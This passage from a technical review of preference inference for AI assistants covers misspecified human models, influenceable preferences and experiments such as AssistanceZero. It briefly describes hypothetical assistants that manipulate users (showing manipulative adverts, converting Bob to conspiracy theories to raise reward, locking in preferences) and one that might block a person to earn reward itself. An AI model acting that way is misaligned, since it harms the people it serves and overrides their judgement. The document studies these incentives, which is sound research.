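None of the common replies refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still accepts that behaviour cannot determine a reward function without a correct account of how rewards lead to behaviour. A reply can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by supplying part of that account.

Observing a person in many contexts isn't enough to separate preferences from habits, because the theorem holds even when the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation. Cao and colleagues' two environments help only because the way the person turns preferences into actions is already known. If the woman moves to a new office and starts using the lift, we might conclude that taking the stairs had been a habit, but only by assuming that habits weaken in unfamiliar surroundings.

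Psychology can supply assumptions of this kind, and they escape the theorem. Evans and colleagues, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Their method considers a limited set of planners that excludes the perverse ones. But psychologists also need assumptions to call something a bias. The experiment with social security numbers showed that irrelevant digits affect what people pay. Calling this an error assumes that people don't want their social security number to affect the price. Nobody would dispute that assumption, but other cases are harder. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. The participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

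The assumption can also come from how researchers collect the data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first give a robot ordinary demonstrations, then give more while paying attention to features they have been told to consider. The method assumes that their preferences stay the same but they choose more carefully with respect to those features. If the commuter ignored hills until someone asked her to think about them, a robot using this method would not take her earlier driving as proof that she doesn't mind hills.

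Researchers can study the planner directly in settings where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues assumed professional tennis players want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. An assistant could learn how people choose in such settings and apply the result where it doesn't know their goals. This avoids the theorem's limitation if people choose the same way in both settings, which can't be determined from serves alone. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the human model and the reward function in separate steps.

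Asking the woman why she takes the stairs doesn't by itself settle what she wants, because Christiano's table already includes her answers, and a perverse planner could produce false ones. Her explanation helps once the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is modest, but it excludes many strange pairs.

Observing a person's reasoning would provide evidence about their preferences that their behaviour lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning are different. We could tell which she wants if we could read those steps and knew what each one meant, though this would be hard to do with a human brain.

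Every working system assumes some planner, and nobody builds an assistant that considers whether people always choose what they hate. But a choice can still have several plausible explanations. Someone who takes the stairs may like them or may do it out of habit. This ambiguity matters most when the assistant can influence what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows someone a manipulative advert, sees her buy the product, and concludes that she really likes it. The purchase also fits the explanation that the advert overrode her judgement. If the system concludes that she likes the product, it has a reason to show her more adverts.

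## How wrong does the inference go when the model of the person is wrong?

Every working assistant assumes something about how the operator turns her goals into actions, and the assumption is always partly wrong. The assistant may mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching, or assume that she plans further ahead than she does, that she saw an option she never noticed, or that she already knows what she likes. Some of these errors hardly matter, while others leave the assistant knowing less about what she wants than if it had never watched her.

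### Mistakes that go the same way every time

The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes but treats them as random, whereas many human mistakes are predictable. For example, people overestimate how often things will turn out well, or care too much about the next few minutes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how such biases affect reward inference. They used simulated people because an experimenter cannot independently check what a real person wants.

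A rational planner can find the value of each state by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Chan and colleagues changed one part of this formula at a time, which gave them eight kinds of imperfect planner:

| Part of the formula | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Taking the highest value | Chooses by the Boltzmann rule |
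| The probabilities behind the average | Misjudges her control over chance events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| The reward | Weighs losses and gains differently, and cares less about each extra point |
| Adding later rewards | Cares mainly about the single best moment |
| Discounting | Plans only a few steps ahead, discounts too steeply, or discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

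They tested these planners in 20 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could be one of four sizes, so there were 4³, or 64, candidate reward functions. The assistant watched up to 30 steps and updated its belief by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, −ln(probability it gave to the true reward function), so lower was better. An assistant that learns nothing gives the true function a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

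When the assistant modeled biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were sometimes worse than its prior.

For example, a driver can buy fuel at the corner or at a cheaper station 20 minutes away. If she cares about price, the cheaper station is worth 4 to her and the corner is worth 1. If she cares about convenience, the values are reversed. But she plans only a few minutes ahead and never considers the distant station, so she stops at the corner either way, and her stop doesn't show which one she cares about.

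An assistant that models a driver as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 expects her to stop at the corner only 5% of the time if she cares about price. After one stop, its belief that she cares about price falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and after three stops it is about 0.0001. More data makes the assistant more certain of a conclusion that the data doesn't support. Chan and colleagues give a similar example in a grid, where a person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. The assistant concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

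### Why a known bias can help

The result was very different when the assistant knew the person's bias exactly. Seven of the eight kinds of planner had at least one setting at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more about θ than 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was the planner that weighs losses and gains differently. A moderately optimistic person's behaviour revealed the most about θ.

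Behaviour reveals a goal only if a different goal would have led to different behaviour, and rational people with different goals often do the same thing. Chan and colleagues show this with a driver who wants to keep up her speed while merging into the right lane, which has two slower cars in it. The unknown θ, how much she cares about speed, has four equally likely values.

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever her θ is. A myopic driver, who plans only three steps ahead, does the same if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if she cares a lot. Leaving the road is bad driving, but the assistant can infer from it that she cares a lot about speed, which it could not infer from the better driver's merge.

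| Steps she plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent belief in her true θ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

The assistant assigned each value a probability of 0.25 before it saw any driving, so it learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. The commuter's occasional wrong turns were informative for the same reason.

To benefit, the assistant needs a roughly correct model of the person's bias. In the random problems, using the wrong model did far more harm than differences between biases did. In many cases, an assistant that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. So did an assistant that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another (planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting too steeply).

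These results are encouraging for designers, but each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once. The assistant also had complete information about the simulated person except for θ and, in some tests, the details of the bias. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this.

### Options she did not have

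An assistant with a correct model of how someone chooses can still infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An assistant that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

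The mistake can even reverse what the assistant learns. Suppose the commuter has three roads to work: the flat river road, the hill road with a climb of 100 metres, and a mountain road with a climb of 200 metres. One morning the river road is under water, so she takes the hill road. The assistant considers it equally likely that she dislikes climbing, with every 100 metres worth −2, or enjoys it, with every 100 metres worth 2. With β = 1, its conclusion depends on which roads it thinks were open to her:

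| Roads the assistant thinks she could take | Belief that she dislikes climbing |
|---|---|
| Hill and mountain (correct) | 0.88 |
| River, hill and mountain | 0.50 |
| River and hill | 0.12 |

In the last row, the assistant doesn't know about the flood or the mountain road, so the hill road looks like the worst choice for someone who dislikes climbing, even though it was the best one she had.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person showed a robot the best path from her own set of options, while the robot assumed a different set. They measured regret, here the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options:

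| Did she have the best option in either set? | Error in the robot's set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of her options are missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | It has extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | It has extra options | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical error did not reduce the reward the robot earned. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Each row had only 24 cases, so the exact averages depend heavily on which sets came up.

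The first two rows cancel because the situations mirror each other. The person would pick the same path from either set, so swapping her set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if each error is as likely as its mirror image. That result doesn't help a designer whose system always errs in the same direction.

The last row is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. If the robot's set includes everything she could have done, it also includes the options she rejected, which are worse than her choice. If the best option of all was available to her, she chose it. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. An app that kept the mountain road in its set would have learned nothing from the commuter's choice, which is better than learning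 the opposite of the truth.

They drew most of the sets at random but also tested one realistic misunderstanding. The person assumed that every path had to end at the goal square, while the robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among several. She therefore demonstrated a long path through lava, although she could have avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The robot inferred that she had considered that option and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67.

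### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct answer?

No model of a person will be exact, so designers would like a guarantee that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred θ. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that this guarantee fails in general but holds under certain conditions. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is zero if the model gives every action the right probability, and it grows as the model's probabilities move away from the real ones.

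Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who differs from the model by as little as they like but whose θ is very far from the one the assistant infers. This person is unusually likely to choose angles very close to the recorded ones. These ranges of angles are so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, but they contain every recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data exactly.

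For the positive result, the model and the person must both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action can then become likelier as θ increases and later become less likely, but it can't become likelier again. Under this condition:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence

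Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error. But some simple problems don't meet the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could therefore have a low or a high θ.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's position. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the assistant a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the assistant's error, and no small flaw in the model caused a sudden large error. The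 assistant had to infer only one number, though, and the program imitated the ten players as a group.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the assistant is even slightly wrong about either the person's discount factor or the state-transition probabilities she uses to plan, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

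The example of the commuter's bridge shows why. If she discounts by 0.9, a bonus of 900 for driving onto the bridge and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel out, so her driving reveals neither. If we mistakenly use a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts for 910 and each crossing is worth 10 less. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes the difference 10,000. However small the error in the discount factor is, some pair of amounts is large enough that the difference outweighs everything else she cares about.

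Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to illustrate errors about the next state. Someone who tries to step right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give an average of 1 for trying to step right, so a person on slippery ground behaves the same way under either. On firm ground, where she always moves straight, the first function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

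An error in β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis, where the assistant knows the person's complete policy and can consider rewards of any size. An assistant that assumes a β twice as high as the real one infers rewards half as large, and these rank all policies in the same order. The assumed β did matter when the assistant interpreted a week of the commuter's driving, because the assistant had only five turns to learn from and two goals to choose between, and neither goal was a scaled-down version of the other.

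### How both results can be right

The two papers allow the assistant to consider different reward functions. Suppose the app knows that the river road costs the commuter 1 now and saves her a climb five steps later. The only unknown is w, the value to her of avoiding the climb. She takes the river road 88% of the time, so with β = 1 it must be worth 2 more to her than the hill road:

γ⁵ × w − 1 = 2

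If she discounts by 0.9, w is 5.08. An app that assumes 0.91 gets 4.81, which is about 5% too low. The same error ruined the inference on the bridge, but it does little harm here because the app's candidate reward functions don't include any with huge bonuses and penalties.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, and their bound limits the average error. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, so one strange counterexample breaks it. They acknowledge that a restricted set of reward functions might avoid the problem if it contains the true one. For example, if an app's reward functions include only minutes and metres climbed, it cannot infer that the commuter is afraid of bridges.

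They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in θ. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves every decision the same. When all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference.

Even where the linear bound applies, it may be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues calculate a limit on how far an error in the discount factor can move the model's predictions from the person's behavior. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their formula limits the KL divergence to 4.4. A model could give a probability of only about 1% to an action the person always takes and still be within that limit. The experiments are better evidence than the bound that small errors are often tolerable, but they cover only a few simple tasks.

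### Learning the bias from data

An assistant can learn a person's biases along with her goals only if it makes some assumptions about how she chooses, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

One approach is to assume what kind of bias a person has and learn its details. Hong and colleagues describe work by Reddy and colleagues, who assumed that people plan sensibly but with a mistaken idea of how the world works. Learning this idea from people's behaviour made the inferred rewards more accurate. Singh and colleagues did something similar for people's attitudes to risk. This fits the finding that assuming the right kind of bias is often enough to improve the inference a lot.

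In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge of the bias. Chan and colleagues write that the method had only a very small advantage over assuming Boltzmann errors. Shah and colleagues blamed the small advantage on their neural network, which was less reliable than an exact planner. Their result therefore doesn't show how much one could learn from the same demonstrations with a better planner.

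In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people are asked to repeat a demonstration while paying attention to particular features. This method doesn't require a general theory of human bias.

### People who are still finding out what they like

So far, the operator has known her own θ. In the assistive bandit, the earlier model by Chan and colleagues, she learns what she likes by trying options, and the assistant can override her picks but never sees the results. An assistant that follows her most frequent choice can leave the pair stuck with the worse of two cafés. Chan and colleagues measured in simulation how much such a misunderstanding hurts performance.

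Their simulated people had 50 rounds and four options, each of which paid 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability. Always picking the best option would earn about 40 points on average. Chan and colleagues trained neural networks as assistants for different kinds of people. The table shows how many points each assistant added or lost compared with leaving the person alone:

| How the person chooses | Assistant knows how she learns | Assistant thinks she already knows the best option |
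|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she believes it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option made four of the five people worse off. It treated their early experiments as settled preferences. Even an assistant with the correct model of the person slightly hurt the one whose plan was nearly optimal, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

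The second person gained the most from having an assistant. Her strategy is poor when she is alone, because she abandons even the best option after one bad result, but as with the myopic driver, a worse strategy can give the assistant more information. She suggests the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0, so the assistant can work out every reward without seeing any. Together they lost 3.5 points compared with always picking the best option, slightly more than the 3.2 lost by the best learner working alone.

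In another version, the assistant chose in each round whether to act itself or let the person act. It learned to try the options first so that she could see what they were like, then to watch what she picked, and finally to keep choosing what seemed to be her favourite. An assistant that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped the first stage.

A wrong model of how the person learns can also do harm. The assistant trained for the person who switches after every loss lowered the score of the first person in the table by 0.60 points, and the one trained for the third person lowered it by 2.18. But the assistant trained for the first person helped all of the first four people. A designer might look for a model that works for many kinds of learner, but the learners tested were all simple programs, and real people may learn in other ways.

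In a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it is important to model how people learn about their preferences. But Chan worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and says it is not at all obvious how to build the idea into practical algorithms. Training a network on simulated people avoids the second problem, because the simulation supplies the model of learning. Chan thinks even a small application with data from real people would have made the paper much stronger.

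### Preferences that the assistant can change

The person in the assistive bandit has fixed tastes and only needs to discover them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people whose θ changes, partly because of what the assistant does. In their model, each action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.

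In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Even if the assistant understands both requests perfectly, it has to decide which to follow. If it tries to maximise her future satisfaction, it might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

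In another example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He does not want to see them at first, so he scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. Ten theories therefore total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points, while doing nothing scores 0. An assistant that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him, even though it is never wrong about what he wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

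A shorter planning horizon can reduce this incentive. If the assistant looks only two steps ahead, the loss of 100 and the gain of 100 cancel, so it has no reason to convert Bob. But Carroll and colleagues found that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

The assistant could instead judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. It would then leave him alone if he began as a sceptic, but if he began as a believer, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories to stop him from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. This rule still leaves the assistant with an incentive to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition has a reason to push him into becoming a poet.

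The case for letting the sceptical Bob decide seems weaker if the assistant instead encourages him to take up running, which he hates at first and later loves. Many people would approve of that, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical description alone may not be enough to determine whose judgement should count. They compared eight ways of deciding, and each one either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many situations the assistant could only do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

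## Does the approach work with many possible goals and real people?

Most of the assistants described so far chose between a small number of goals, such as two shapes, six recipes or 64 reward functions, and most were tested with programs standing in for people. Someone building a house could have any of an enormous number of houses in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with real players in a game that has this many possible goals. The game is modelled on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes.

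### A hidden blueprint

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The person sees a blueprint of a house as translucent blocks laid over the world, but the assistant sees only the world and her actions in it. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, counting every block type and position, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

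The blueprint is θ. The reward depends on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current structure into the blueprint:

reward for a step = edit distance before the step − edit distance after it

A correct placement or removal therefore earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one costs them 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. The blueprints they used came from a much smaller dataset of houses that participants in an earlier study had built however they liked. These houses have regular features such as walls and roofs, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. Some kinds of help also need less information than others. An assistant can dig out the foundation as soon as the person has marked its outline, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing exactly what she wants.

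### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

With a fixed human model, the game becomes an assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the blueprint, but built 0% of the house without it.

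If a placement gains 1 point when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, it is worth making only when the assistant is more than 50% sure of it. Early in training, the assistant's guesses are usually wrong, so the clearest pattern in the rewards is that building loses points. The rewards are also noisy, because they include points for the person's actions and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. From these rewards alone, PPO had to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time.

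The best of many variants built 7.2% of the house. It had no memory of earlier steps, got extra feedback about block types, and earned reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the house separately

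Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, which it can do because it knows the rules. An assistant can't simulate the building game in the same way, because what happens next depends on the person and the reward depends on the blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

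| Output | What it gives | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A probability for each of the assistant's actions | The actions that the search preferred |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that actually followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each position | The real blueprint |
| Person's action | A probability for each thing she might do next | What the simulated person did |

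The goal output gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, instead of a probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints. This is enough to score a step, because the points for a block depend only on what the blueprint has at that position. If the network gives a position a 0.7 chance of stone, 0.2 of air and 0.1 of wood, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

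To choose an action, the assistant repeats this simulation many times:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring actions that the network recommends, that did well in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction of what she will do.
3. It works out the new state of the world and uses the goal output to estimate the reward.
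4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where it uses the value output to estimate the remaining reward. It then updates its estimates for all the steps that led there.

The network predicts the house again after each simulated action by the person, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn along the way. The shortcut that assumes the next step will remove all uncertainty can't do this.

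Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses that they had not seen in training. The simulated person imitated recordings of real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

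AssistanceZero did just as well when it stopped searching after training and followed the network's action output directly (27.3%). The search improved what the network learned, but the finished assistant didn't need it. It did need memory. In a separate test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with memory and −0.6% without it, meaning that its mistakes slightly outweighed its help.

### A human model from 18 recordings

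AssistanceZero has to be trained with a simulated person because its training took about eight million steps, far more than real people could play. Laidlaw and colleagues built their models of human players from 18 recorded games by five people. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

They compared eight models of three kinds. Two were driven purely by reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three used imitation, predicting a player's next action from the recordings. The other three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. A piKL model searches for actions that bring the house closer to the blueprint, but favours actions that are likely according to the imitation model.

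The table shows the best imitation and piKL models. Cross entropy here measures how badly each model predicts the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
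| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-driven models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted best but built more slowly than people, probably because small errors accumulated over a long game. Adding planning brought its speed close to people's with little loss of accuracy. Some of this match comes from tuning, because Laidlaw and colleagues could adjust how closely the planner followed the imitation model and chose a setting that predicted well and built at a human pace.

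They also trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with piKL models did best, and those trained with reward-driven models did worst. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' earlier finding, in much smaller problems, that assuming Boltzmann errors can mislead an assistant. The piKL model is still unrealistic because it plans as though the other player will do nothing. It therefore never plans to teach the assistant, although it may reproduce some teaching from the recordings.

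Laidlaw and colleagues used a piKL model as the simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, like autocomplete in a code editor. The other began with the same training, then learned to imitate the experienced player in the recordings. The simulated person placed or broke 245 blocks when building alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the imitation assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

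The imitation assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, so more recordings might have improved it. AssistanceZero also had little human data, but it could practise with the human model in millions of new situations.

### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people and gave each a different house from the test set. Each participant built their house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

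Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the others itself, although nobody had programmed a rule for this. This probably worked because people seldom break blocks that belong in the house and walls in the training houses are mostly level, so one broken block was evidence that the whole row was extra.

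This is strong evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from a real person's actions, but the experiment was easier than ordinary life in several ways. For example, the training and test houses came from the same dataset, so the assistant had practised on the kind of goal it was tested on. It might have been less helpful to someone who wanted to build a bridge or a ruined castle.

The participants also had a complete blueprint on the screen and had already built the house once, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds. In the terms of the original game, the experimenters had ensured that the operator knew θ and that θ stayed fixed. But a person designing her own house might put up a wall just to see how it looks, and the assistant could take this as a sign that she wants three more.

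Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by RLHF. They explain that raters in RLHF normally compare single responses, but more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and raters can't easily judge whether a step left is more useful than a step up. Raters could perhaps compare longer stretches of play instead, so the study leaves open which method would do better. AssistanceZero has also not been proven to find the best policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe it as effective in experiments but without guarantees.

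### Goals that do not fit on a grid

Some later work reuses the Minecraft setup, including an open-source demonstration that the company Gensyn describes in *Introducing BlockAssist*. Other researchers have tried to handle goals that can't be written as a grid of blocks, such as "make the living room cosy".

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) say in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that AssistanceZero and other existing solvers cannot be applied to goals expressed in natural language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how the user would respond to a question or a wrong action, and chooses the option with the higher expected reward after costs.

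This lets the assistant compare asking with acting and being corrected. In the commuter's choice between a route worth 10 points and one worth 4, asking was worth 9 on average because she lost 1 point by answering the question. If she could instead reject a wrong suggestion before driving, also losing 1 point, suggesting a route would be worth 9.5 on average, because she would have to correct the app only half the time.

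REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences on a test of household planning, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically to ask questions. REVOIR also asked roughly a fifth as many questions. However, language models simulated the users.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, tested a similar idea with real people steering a robot arm by joystick. A language model looks at a description of the scene and repeatedly proposes goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning the plate. The robot works out how it would move for each goal and compares this with the direction in which the person is pushing:

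P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

Similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The robot updates its belief using the Boltzmann formula, with similarity in place of value. If β is 1 and a person pushes straight towards the oven, with the plate at right angles to her push, the robot's belief that she wants the oven rises from 0.50 to 0.73 after one reading and 0.88 after two. The robot starts to help once its belief exceeds 0.8, and even then its own motion makes up only 10% of the mixture, so the person can easily overrule it. If her push fits none of the goals, the robot leaves her in full control.

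In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to steering without help and to two other assistants. Participants finished tasks about as quickly and as often as they did without help, but spent less time working the joystick. On the first attempt at an unfamiliar task, the person had to steer the whole way. The robot then used a recording of her movements to write a program for helping with that task, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded.

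AssistanceZero learned to predict houses by checking its guesses against the real blueprints, but recordings of everyday life don't come with the person's goal attached. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to infer goals without these labels. The model watches someone's actions and lists several possible goals with a probability q for each. Its score in training is:

Σ q × log(P(actions | goal) × P(goal)) − Σ q × log q

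The score is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. For example, if there are two goals and P(actions | goal) × P(goal) is 0.06 for one and 0.02 for the other, the best probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues found that small models trained this way were faster and more accurate than methods that redo the Bayesian calculation each time, and they report that one gave people effective help in real time. The method still depends on a model of the person, because a planner or another language model has to supply P(actions | goal). If that model is wrong, the assistant learns the same mistakes.

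### Helping without inferring a goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed to avoid inferring goals when there are many possible ones or nobody can list them. Their assistant instead tries to increase a person's empowerment, which is her ability to control what happens around her. For instance, it can clear boxes from a hallway so that she can reach more rooms, without knowing which one she wants.

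Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's present action affects where things end up later:

empowerment at one moment = average of log₂[P(later state | her action) ÷ P(later state)]

The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these values over time.

Suppose a person at a junction tries to go left or right equally often. If a box blocks the right-hand corridor and she ends up in the left one either way, her action makes no difference and her empowerment is 0. If the assistant moves the box, each action leads to a different corridor, and her empowerment is log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1 bit. The assistant doesn't need to know which corridor she prefers.

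However, the measure depends on how much her actions vary. Suppose she always tries to go left and the box is in the left-hand corridor. Moving the box would help her a great deal, but her empowerment at the junction is 0 with or without it because her action never varies. The assistant has a reason to move the box only if doing so lets her reach places where she acts less predictably.

Myers and colleagues proved a link between empowerment and reward:

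her average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(total effective empowerment)

The result requires that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that she can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It guarantees a minimum only for the average over all these goals, so a particular person can still do badly. This minimum falls as β rises, so the guarantee is weakest for the most rational people.

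They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated person who imitated human players. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

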